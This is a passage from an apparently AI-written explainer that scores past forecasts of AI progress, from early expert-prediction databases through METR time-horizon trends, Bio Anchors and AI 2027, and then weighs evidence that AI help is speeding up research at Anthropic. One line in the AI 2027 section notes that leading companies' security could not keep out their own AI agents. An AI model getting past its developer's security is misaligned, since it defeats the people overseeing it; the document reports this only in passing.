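Armstrong and Sotala also tested two popular jokes about AI forecasters. The first is that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. The data didn't support this, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. The second joke, that AI is always about 20 years away, had some support. Of the 62 predictions the paper attributed to experts, 21 placed AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 from non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts' predictions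 were no different from those of non-experts, or from those of forecasters who had already been proved wrong.

The comparison with non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016) noticed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the published data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction rested on "expert authority" rather than on a model or an argument. Kurzweil, Moravec, Good, Rodney Brooks and Jürgen Schmidhuber each appeared on both sides of the comparison. Sotala (2016) accepted the correction in a post with the same title and pointed out that Grace could find the error only because the data were public.

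Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by who had made them:

| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, and people trying to build general AI are the most optimistic. They may know more about it, or they may have chosen the work because they were already optimistic. Armstrong still saw a preference for 10 to 25 years in every group except the last, though he called the data incredibly sparse.

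The database also overrepresents certain people. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* removed duplicates and other doubtful entries, leaving 65 predictions. Muehlhauser traced 46 of these to three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and one writer's interviews in 2011 and 2012. Surveys tend to give dates about a decade later than public statements by similar people, as one would expect if people with startling views are more likely to publish them.

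The stronger claim, that forecasters keep moving the date back, is hard to test with these data because most of the predictions were made within 20 years of one another. However, all six predictions from before 1980 put AI less than 30 years away, the overall median, which would happen by chance only $0.5^6$, or 1.6%, of the time. Many of the later predictions aren't due yet. For predictions made since 2000, the median date is 2033 among researchers working on general AI and 2051 among other AI researchers.

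### Hanson's centuries

Shannon warned in 1963 that people tend to extrapolate in a straight line while technology tends to grow exponentially, so their forecasts are too conservative. An informal survey by the economist Robin Hanson half a century later is a good test of this warning. He asked AI experts he met how far their own subfield had come in the past 20 years, as a share of the distance to human-level ability. A typical answer was 5 to 10%, with no sign of acceleration. At that pace, the whole distance would take two to four centuries.

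The division assumes that every percentage point takes equally long. Suppose a subfield went from 1% of human level to 11% in 20 years. At a constant rate, the remaining 89 points would take another 178 years. But if its ability grew exponentially, it increased 11-fold in those 20 years and needs to increase only about ninefold to reach human level, which would take another 18 years. The starting point also matters. A subfield that went from 20% to 30% in 20 years would need another 140 years at a constant rate, or 59 years with exponential growth.

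Nobody knows which curve is right, because nobody has defined 10% of human-level vision. Hanson can cite cases like chess, where exponential growth in computing produced only linear gains in ratings. But the experts' percentages were impressions, whereas Elo ratings are calculated from the results of thousands of games.

A more serious problem with the percentages Hanson collected is that they imply an implausible increase in computing power. They put human-level AI 372 years away, or 18.6 periods of 20 years. In the 20 years before he began asking, the computing power available to AI researchers grew about a thousandfold. At the same pace, it would grow by a further factor of $1000^{18.6}$, or about $10^{56}$, before AI reached human level. Even perfectly efficient conventional chips would then need more energy than the Earth has ever received from the sun. Evolution produced human intelligence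 with vastly less, so the percentages must be misleading. Experts probably underestimate how quickly AI can cover the last part of the distance.

The result also depends on who is asked. In a much larger survey in 2016, AI researchers answered a similar question, and the same straight-line extrapolation gave 36 years. For those with at least 20 years in their subfield, it gave 142 years. Two-thirds of the respondents said progress was accelerating, which is a reason not to extrapolate in a straight line.

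Human-level AI hasn't arrived, so Hanson's forecast that it would take centuries hasn't strictly been disproved. But at the pace behind his forecast, AI would have moved only another 3.5 to 7 percentage points of the way there between 2012 and 2026, and language models gained far more than that on academic exams in about four years. In October 2023, Stein-Perlman, Salvatier and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task, if science continues undisrupted. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. That is also only a forecast, but few researchers now seem to share the view of Hanson's experts. The experts' estimate still looks reasonable for robot hands, which have improved much more slowly.

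## How have forecasts of AI progress made since 2016 scored?

The 352 AI researchers in Katja Grace's 2016 survey gave dates. Many of those dates have now passed, so they can be checked against events, unlike the percentages Hanson's experts gave. Since then forecasters have entered tournaments, extrapolated benchmark scores and published detailed scenarios, often looking only a year or two ahead. Here, "too slow" means that AI progressed faster than forecast, and "too fast" means that it progressed more slowly.

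### The same survey, six years apart

The 2016 survey covered 32 tasks, from writing a high-school history essay to folding laundry. For each one, researchers said how many years it would take until AI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being able to do it. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, Levermore (2023) compared the median answers with the state of AI in early 2023. He judged that AI had managed ten of the tasks, while the researchers' answers implied about nine.

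He also calculated a Brier score, which is the average of

$$(p - o)^2,$$

where $p$ is the probability a forecaster gave and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.19. If they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, or had divided every waiting time by 1.5, they would have scored 0.26 or 0.27. So they had no large bias in either direction.

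The researchers were less good at predicting which tasks AI would do first. Giving all 32 tasks the same 31% chance, the share that came true, would have scored 0.21. That is a harsh comparison, because nobody knew the share in 2016, and Levermore's method of rounding probabilities down probably worsened the researchers' score. But most of their success came from getting the overall pace right. AI turned out better than they expected at text and programming, and worse at games and robotics.

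The grades also involve judgement, because the survey asked when one of the best-resourced laboratories could do a task within a year if it chose to, and outsiders can see only what laboratories publish. Levermore's 90% interval for the number of tasks achieved is 7 to 15.

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded the same survey by its median dates and found that six tasks came earlier than expected and six came later or were overdue. The researchers predicted 2023 for the history essay, which was exactly right. Alexander writes that he would have been in awe of them if Grace hadn't repeated the survey in summer 2022.

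The 2022 panel's forecasts were far too late. By the time Alexander wrote in 2023, AI had achieved nine of the tasks, all before the panel's median dates. The panel had given each of eight of these tasks less than a 10% chance of being achieved so soon. Because Grace had kept the old questions, the list included tasks that AI had already done. For example, the panel expected a program to beat top poker players in 2027, but one had done so in 2019.

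Alexander's observation that no task came later than the 2022 panel expected was bound to be true, because the panel's earliest date was 2024. ChatGPT is better evidence. It came out about three months after the survey closed, and Alexander's judges decided that it could do five further tasks, which the panel had expected to take between four and ten years.

Alexander suspects that many researchers answered with whatever delay sounds reasonable for a hard problem. If an event came in 2023, someone who always says "six years" would have been off by one year in the 2016 survey and by five in the 2022 survey. The median shift in forecast dates between the surveys was three years. It would have been zero if researchers had been forecasting particular dates and had learned nothing new, and six years if they had only been expressing how far away the events felt.

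In 2016, researchers gave a median date of 2061 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their median date for machines that could do every occupation better and more cheaply was 2138. Grace had meant these as two wordings of one question, so the 77-year difference suggests that few of the researchers had a settled view.

### Superforecasters and AI experts

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) tested people who forecast more carefully: 80 superforecasters, who had excellent records on short-term questions about politics and economics, and 89 experts on AI and other risks. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that they worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and competed for prizes. They last revised their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

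By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had put on what actually happened in AI:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
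| Score reached on Massive Multitask Language Understanding | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress on all four, and the superforecasters underestimated it by more. The same people were too optimistic about green technology, so a general tendency to underrate technology doesn't explain these errors. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the climate experts' had been $3.50.

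Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were almost equally accurate. Individually, neither group's members beat a formula that continued the current trend, or even one that predicted no change. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but still didn't beat the trend formula. This is weaker evidence for extrapolation than it seems, because many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and a formula can easily predict both. The result also doesn't show that the formula would have been more accurate on the AI questions alone.

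Other records of this kind are hard to interpret. Alexander cites figures that Vasco Grilo collected from Metaculus, a website where thousands of people forecast events and get scored. Their forecasts beat a simple rule based on how often something has happened before, but by less on 56 questions about AI (0.88 points) than on all 1,373 questions (1.25 points). The AI questions may just have been harder.

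The State of AI Report, an annual review, ends with about ten predictions for the coming year and grades them in the next edition. Of the 69 it made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. Muehlhauser's objection to old technology forecasts applies here too, since nobody knows how many of these predictions a well-informed guesser would have got right.

### Forecasting 2025 one year ahead

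Around the start of 2025, a survey by the AI Digest collected forecasts from 421 people of how AI would perform that year. Most had worked on AI or studied it, though usually for five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at everything by 2030. Epoch AI, which helped review the results, compared the median forecasts with the best scores at the end of the year.

The median forecasts were almost exact on two benchmarks. On RE-Bench, where 1 is the level of human experts at open-ended machine-learning problems, the forecast was 1.1 and the result was 1.13, though the model that set the record attempted only five of the seven problems. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The medians were seven points too high on SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark, and nearly 13 points too low on OSWorld,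 which tests simple computer use.

The forecasters did worst on Cybench, a set of tasks from professional hacking competitions. The best model scored 35% when they made their forecasts. They expected the top score to rise to 62%, but it reached 82%.

Epoch AI guesses at two causes, based on the explanations that a few dozen respondents gave for their Cybench forecasts. Some respondents hadn't extrapolated the existing trend. They said that the tasks seemed very hard, without making clear how they got from that to a number. Others thought that AI companies would avoid publishing high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. Better knowledge of AI could not have helped either group much, because the first hadn't used the trend and the second was predicting what companies would publish.

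On SWE-bench Verified, many forecasters did extrapolate from past scores, and their forecasts were too high. They pointed out that scores had been climbing steeply and that companies trained their models with this test in mind. Epoch AI finds these arguments sound and isn't sure why scores didn't get closer to 90%. But the median forecast of 88% was very demanding, because it required a single model to solve more of the problems than all the models Epoch AI had run on the benchmark had solved between them (87%).

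The largest error was in the revenue forecast. The median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. About half of the error came from an outdated starting figure. The survey gave $4.7 billion, using OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, when the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The other half came from underestimating growth. The forecast implied that revenue would reach 3.4 times the survey's starting figure, but it reached about 4.8 times the true total for the end of 2024.

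By contrast, forecasters overestimated how many Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. They expected 2%, but only about 0.6% did.

The AI Futures Project announced a 2026 round of the survey in January. Its questions cover benchmark scores, revenues, public opinion and how much AI speeds up programmers. Most can't be scored until the year is over.

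### Extrapolating agents' scores by formula

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) used a statistical model instead of judgement to make forecasts in February 2025 for January 2026. It gave separate forecasts for low and high elicitation. Elicitation is the effort developers put into getting the best performance out of a language model.

| Benchmark | Formula's forecast for January 2026 | Survey median for end of 2025 | Best score at end of 2025 |
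|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% (low), 87% (high) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% (low), 66% (high) | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

On two of the three benchmarks, the formula's high figure was about as good as the human median. On RE-Bench it was much worse. It predicted that AI would reach expert-level performance around December 2026, but AI did so about a year earlier. The 95% interval included the right date, but it ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which is too wide for that to be strong evidence of accuracy.

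The paper had warned that its model left out one possible source of progress, large increases in the computing power an AI system uses while working on a problem. Survey respondents could take that into account. Those who forecast high RE-Bench scores often argued that such tasks suit reasoning models.

### A test of METR's trend

METR's time horizon allows a cleaner test, because METR published a trend in March 2025 and has measured many models since. It estimated that horizons doubled every 207 days, or about seven months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the newest model on the chart, had a 50% horizon of about 60 minutes. Continuing from there, the horizon $t$ days later should be

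$$h(t) = 60 \cdot 2^{t/207} \text{ minutes}.$$

Claude Opus 4.5 came out 273 days after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Claude Opus 4.6 came out after 346 days.

According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR also noted in its original report that progress might have sped up in 2024, to one doubling every three to five months. That estimate was based on only six data points. The table includes a line for a doubling time of four months, the middle of that range.

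| Model | Predicted, 207-day doubling | Predicted, four-month doubling | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 150 minutes | 280 minutes | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 190 minutes | 430 minutes | 720 minutes |

The 207-day trend was too slow both times. At that pace, a 12-hour horizon wasn't due until March 2027, 13 months after Opus 4.6 came out.

The result for Opus 4.5 isn't conclusive by itself, because METR's estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of two, and half of 320 minutes is close to the prediction. But the interval for Opus 4.6 starts at 300 minutes, well above the predicted 190. The starting point could also be wrong. Anthropic's figure of 90 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet would raise the prediction for Opus 4.6 to about 290 minutes, still slightly below the interval. The four-month line passes comfortably, although its prediction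 for Opus 4.6 is also somewhat low.

Even the slow trend line was much more accurate than a forecast of no change. It predicted 1.7 doublings of the horizon between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, about half of the 3.6 that occurred.

METR reports that it checked its trend with several tests, each making 10,000 random changes to the data. The forecast date for month-long tasks didn't depend much on which tasks or models were included. These tests show how far errors in the existing data could shift the trend, but they can't show whether future models will follow it.

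The faster trend can now be tested in a similar way. *METR Time Horizons* extended the trend in three ways: with the original doubling time of seven months, with a new doubling time of 3.5 months, and with progress slowing back to the old rate by the end of 2026. For a year after Opus 4.5, the seven-month line gives a time horizon of about 17 hours and the 3.5-month line about 57 hours. The time horizon reported for GPT-6 Astra, a work week of about 40 hours, is closer to the 3.5-month line. But METR had changed its tasks by then, so this test is weaker than the one with Opus 4.6.

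### Biological anchors

Forecasts that combine several trends can go wrong in more ways. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, known as *Biological Anchors*, tried to predict when transformative AI would arrive, based on computing power. It estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, using five guesses based on biology. One was the amount of calculation in all animal brains over the whole of evolution, about $10^{45}$ operations. The report then projected how fast developers' "effective compute" would grow, which is the computation they can afford multiplied by the efficiency of their algorithms. Projected effective compute reached the estimated requirement around the 2050s.

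Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares the inputs to Cotra's forecast with later figures, using a 2025 report card by John Crox. Cotra came close on how much companies would spend and how quickly computing would get cheaper, and so foresaw most of the boom in data centres. She didn't allow for longer training runs. Her big error was in algorithms, which she expected to become 1.3 times as efficient each year, while Epoch AI's figure was 3.0 times. Altogether, she expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

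On a logarithmic scale, the algorithms account for about three-quarters of that gap. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image-recognition programs, in which the computation needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months, a 1.7-fold gain each year. She assumed a slower rate because researchers can improve faster on a narrow, well-defined test than on the broad abilities that transformative AI would need. But matching AlexNet was an easy task by then, with few large gains left, and progress at the frontier turned out to be much faster than even the study's rate.

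An error in the assumed growth rate compounds each year. If training transformative AI takes $10^{12}$ times as much effective compute as developers had in 2020, they would reach that amount in 22 years at 3.6-fold annual growth, but in 12 years at 10.7-fold growth. When Crox put the newer figures into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, its forecast date moved from 2043 to 2030.

The correct rate of algorithmic progress is still uncertain. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is sixfold a year, in a range from 1 to 50. Cotra said that she had spent the least time on algorithms, and her forecast is sometimes described as a good model with one wrong number, but only the model's inputs have been scored. Nobody knows yet whether its biological guesses are useful for estimating how much computation transformative AI needs. The revised date of 2030 agrees with what many forecasters now expect,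 but that agreement doesn't show that the date is right.

Cotra now also makes one-year forecasts. In January 2026 she named an easier task and a harder task in each of five areas. She thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing each easier task by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance of doing each harder one. She scored these forecasts in August, with help from two AI models, in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

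AI had clearly done two of the easier tasks. It had finished a Pokémon game, and several systems had earned perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. It could probably also make a simple two-hour video game. It had arguably done one of the harder tasks, producing research worthy of a top mathematics journal, although it might not be able to write the paper well enough. No AI was known to have organised a wedding.

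Cotra concludes that milestones are arriving 30 to 50% faster than she predicted. She bases this on how early in the year they came. The number of milestones alone doesn't show it, because her probabilities implied that about four easier tasks and one harder task would be done by December. Her forecast for the time horizon already looked clearly too slow by March.

### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is one of the few forecasts that have proved too fast in many respects. In it, AI takes over the programming work at a leading AI company in early 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. It gives many figures for specific dates, so the AI Futures Project can compare real progress with the scenario's pace.

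Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, put the real pace at about 65% of the predicted one. At that rate, a year of the scenario takes about 18 months. The results varied widely between measures:

- The best score on SWE-bench Verified was 74.5% in mid-2025, and the scenario had 85%, up from 72%. Progress was therefore about a fifth as fast as predicted.
- OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.
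- OpenAI's value reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than a leading company reached it in the scenario.
- AI sped up AI research less than predicted, mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo now think it had given less of a boost at the start than they believed.

Whether the time-horizon forecast succeeded depends on whether it is judged by the model behind the scenario or by the graph the team published, which contained an error. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical path from the model, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown in the graph. The lower figure is the fairer score for the published forecast because readers in 2025 had only the graph.

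Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category because seven of their 15 individual predictions concerned computing power. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70 and 90%. Some of that rise may come from leaving out some of the older predictions, including the one for SWE-bench Verified, which had been much too fast. The team also records some misses. The scenario predicted that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026, but it hadn't, and the leading companies' security wasn't good enough to keep out their own AI agents. The largest error was about how much the public would care about AI.

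These grades come from the people who made the forecasts, though they publish their calculations. Naam's estimate that *AI 2027* is more than 100 times too high can be consistent with a pace of 65%, because he compares the scenario with the length of tasks that agents complete in real work, while Lifland and Kokotajlo compare it mostly with benchmarks, money and computing power. A forecast can be fairly accurate on those measures but inaccurate about practical usefulness.

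### Which way the errors went

| Forecast | Made | Predicted | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers: tasks achieved out of 32 by early 2023 | 2016 | about 9 | 10 | slightly slow |
| Cotra: yearly growth of effective compute | 2020 | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold | too slow |
| AI researchers: high-school history essay | 2022 | 2025 | 2023 | too slow |
| Superforecasters: Mathematical Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2022 | 2.3% chance | happened | too slow |
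| Survey: RE-Bench, end of 2025 | around January 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 | almost none |
| Survey: FrontierMath, end of 2025 | around January 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | almost none |
| Survey: OSWorld, end of 2025 | around January 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | too slow |
| Survey: Cybench, end of 2025 | around January 2025 | 62% | 82% | too slow |
| Survey: SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | around January 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | too fast |
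| Survey: revenue of three AI companies | around January 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | too slow |
| Survey: Americans most worried about technology | around January 2025 | 2% | 0.6% | too fast |
| Formula: Cybench, high elicitation | February 2025 | 66% | 82% | too slow |
| Formula: RE-Bench | February 2025 | 0.73 | 1.13 | too slow |
| METR's trend: horizon in February 2026 | March 2025 | 190 minutes | 720 minutes | too slow |
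| *AI 2027*: SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | April 2025 | 85% | 74.5% | too fast |
| *AI 2027*: OpenAI's revenue, end of 2025 | April 2025 | $18 billion | $20 billion | slightly slow |
| *AI 2027*: overall pace in 2025 | April 2025 | 100% | about 65% | too fast |

Most of the forecasts that missed underestimated progress, but their errors are far from independent. More than half of the rows concern 2025, and the same few models set the records on most of the benchmarks. If reasoning models had improved less than expected that year, many of these forecasts would have overestimated progress.

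The survey and *AI 2027* both overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified because they predicted that the steep rise would continue close to the test's maximum. On broader measures, AI progressed faster than METR's long-run trend since 2019 but slower than predicted by *AI 2027*, the best-known scenario of rapid acceleration.

### From one-year scores to thirty-year forecasts

Someone who accurately predicts next year's benchmark scores has the current rate of progress about right, but may not know when that rate will change or what a given benchmark score will mean for the economy. In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to outperform workers at everything by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than people who expected this later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Likewise, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the tournament's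 first 38 questions and beliefs about the risks to humanity by 2100.

Forecasters could even succeed in the short term through habits that fail over longer periods. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, Sempere gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening each year. There is a 90% chance that it doesn't happen within five years, in which case a forecaster who said "practically zero" has a better record than one who said 2%. Sempere thinks good short-term forecasters may learn to expect little change without noticing that they learned it in a quiet period.

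In the 2016 survey, the panel's forecasts for the first six or seven years had no clear bias, but it didn't expect AI to prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals until 2066. By August 2026, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with software-checked proofs, and Cotra judged that AI had reached that level in spirit. If she is right, the panel's date was about 40 years too late. The panel also expected robots to fold laundry earlier than they did.

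That comparison is biased, however. By 2026, a forecast for 2066 can have proved too slow but not too fast, because 2066 is still 40 years away. The long-range forecasts that can already be scored will therefore mostly be too slow, even if the forecasters were right on average.

Evidence on forecasts made decades ahead is scarce and comes from other subjects. Sempere mentions a 2023 study in which experts on world politics had forecast slowly changing quantities 25 years ahead, with a Brier score of 0.07. That is much better than the AI researchers' 0.19, but things that rarely change may be easy to forecast.

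A long-range AI forecast may also be hard to score when its date arrives. METR warns that nobody has defined exactly which tasks its time horizon represents, so reasonable people could extend the task set to month-long work in different ways and get quite different trends. For instance, most month-long projects involve working with others, which METR's present tasks leave out. Two forecasters could both predict a one-month horizon for 2028 and then disagree about whether AI had reached it.

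The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030, eight years after the forecasts were made. The results will show whether people who forecast accurately over eight years differ from less accurate forecasters in their views about the rest of the century.

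## Is AI progress speeding up because AI now helps with the research?

Many forecasts of revolutionary change need AI progress to speed up, because at its present pace it would arrive too late for them. *AI 2027*, for example, relies on each generation of AI to speed up work on the next. This makes a large difference to the dates. In spring 2026 Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, expected a mere continuation of the trend to bring something like AGI in three to four years, while an acceleration could bring it in one to two. (Todd founded the AI safety organisation 80,000 Hours.)

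Statistics can help show whether progress has sped up. It is much harder to show that AI was the reason, because a company that uses more AI is usually also hiring, buying chips and trying new methods.

### Finding a bend in the line

A common way to look for a change of slope is to fit

$$y = a + bT + c\,\max(0,\; T - T_0),$$

where $y$ is the index, $T$ is a model's release date and $T_0$ is the date of the possible bend. The last term is zero until $T_0$, so the slope is $b$ at first and $b + c$ afterwards. A computer tries every possible $T_0$ and keeps the one with the smallest squared errors.

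Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, which would make $b + c$ about 1.9 times $b$. If the newer rate is 14 points a year, the older one was a little over 7.

Trying many dates makes it easy to find a bend that isn't there. If a test gives a false alarm 5% of the time at any one date, the chance of at least one false alarm across 20 unrelated dates is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real risk is lower, but still well above 5%. The best check is whether later results stay on the new line, and Epoch AI's index has so far kept rising at about the faster rate.

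But fitting a faster trend to past data doesn't show why progress sped up, and AI's help with research is an unlikely cause because the best models of April 2024 had time horizons of only about four minutes. *METR Time Horizons* links the faster trend to reinforcement learning. While reinforcement learning used only a small part of developers' computing budgets, they could expand it much faster than the budgets themselves. Raising its share from 1% to 50% multiplies the computing it uses by 50, on top of any growth in the total budget, but after that its share can at most double. The post therefore forecast a return to slower progress in 2026 or 2027.

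A single large jump can also look like a change in slope. Suppose an index normally rises 10 points a year, and one unusually big model adds an extra 5. The index rises 15 points that year, then goes back to rising 10 points a year.

Todd considered this possibility for Claude Mythos Preview, which seemed to represent six months of progress in two on Anthropic's version of the index. He thought the most likely explanations were chance, Anthropic catching up with its rivals, and an unusually large increase in training compute. Mythos cost users about five times as much, which suggested a much larger model. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* also warned that the jump might be temporary and that Anthropic might have optimised more heavily for its internal benchmarks.

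Todd suggested watching for an 80% time horizon of about six hours as a sign of acceleration. METR's chart put Mythos at about four hours, a shortfall within the usual margin of error.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR has since studied newer models, including some that Anthropic hasn't released. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November, after 11 weeks of work. Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for internal models and data on training compute, algorithmic efficiency, staffing and how much code its employees wrote. METR also interviewed about 15 employees.

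METR's main estimate is that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on Anthropic's version of the index. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The comparison period starts at about the time of Epoch AI's bend, so this would be a second speed-up.

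Adding recent internal models, which are unreleased, raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three internal models that finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single step up at Mythos and otherwise no change in pace.

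The result also depends on the method of analysing the benchmarks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up. It thinks AI now accounts for most of the speed-up, tentatively about 80%, but that other causes probably played a larger part in late 2025. If Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, the 80% estimate implies that without AI's help the pace would be about 1.2 times what it was before. This attribution is a judgement based on interviews, surveys and internal data, since nobody could repeat the year's research without AI.

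Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information, removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, as saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

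The assessment still deserves more weight than a company's own claim. METR takes no payment from AI developers, though they give it access and free use of their models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. According to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the assessment, METR finds a large acceleration surprising because diminishing returns and the dependence on compute should make it hard to achieve. The people who made the assessment still disagree, but most now believe the pace has roughly doubled.

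METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### Catching up and spending more

A company can double its own rate of progress without the frontier moving any faster. Suppose the frontier rises 14 points a year and a company starts a full year behind. If it catches up within a year, its best score rises 28 points. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration in public data came from catching up in this way. METR similarly lists unusually slow growth between 2023 and 2025 as one reason it may have overestimated the speed-up. If Anthropic was partly catching up, we would also expect the lower figure of 1.4 when other developers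 are included. But this explanation gets weaker the longer the fast pace lasts, because a company can't catch up once it is in front.

OpenAI's researchers also rely heavily on agents. iXBT reports that the time agents work for each researcher has grown 11-fold, to the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days every day. At OpenAI's public prices, the median researcher used about $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October. Yet OpenAI's version of the index has risen only 17% faster since August 2025 than Epoch AI's has for the whole frontier since late 2024. An average over more than a year could hide a recent acceleration, and the two versions of the index may not match exactly. Still, a 17% difference is hard to reconcile with the idea that heavy use of agents soon doubles the pace of progress everywhere.

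According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, but they leave open how much of the gain came from AI.

Their finding can be consistent with METR's. METR ruled out training compute as the explanation, but developers also spend money on staff, data and experiments. They also pay to run agents, and an economist could count that spending as a larger input while METR could count it as help from AI. If a company buys ten times as much agent work and its research speeds up, both descriptions are correct. For a forecast, it matters whether the research would keep speeding up if the spending stopped growing.

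### How much more do researchers get done?

Researchers also estimate AI's contribution from surveys and counts of code. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity rather than quality. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that if each line of code is as good as before and the code is no wordier, coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

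Even a large gain in productivity speeds up research by less, because researchers also need computing power for their experiments. Todd reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research put the true gain in labour productivity at about 1.6-fold in spring 2026, and says this would raise the overall pace of progress only about 1.2-fold. A simple formula with this property is

$$P = L^{a}\,C^{\,1-a},$$

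where $P$ is the pace of progress, $L$ is effective labour and $C$ is compute. Setting $1.6^a = 1.2$ gives $a \approx 0.39$. The same value turns a fourfold gain in productivity into a 1.7-fold gain in pace, in line with Anthropic's own estimate that it would come to less than twofold.

The last column below applies this formula to what Anthropic's staff have reported about their own productivity.

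| Model they used | Self-reported productivity | Implied pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 times (median) | 1.3 times |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 4 times (geometric mean) | 1.7 times |
| Claude Mythos 5 | about 6 times | 2.0 times |
| Most capable internal model | about 12 times | 2.6 times |

The reported gains are probably too high. The developers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down, and Anthropic's figures come partly from informal polls. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a literal fourfold gain would mean AI helps Anthropic as much as having every technical employee work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. It calls this very unlikely.

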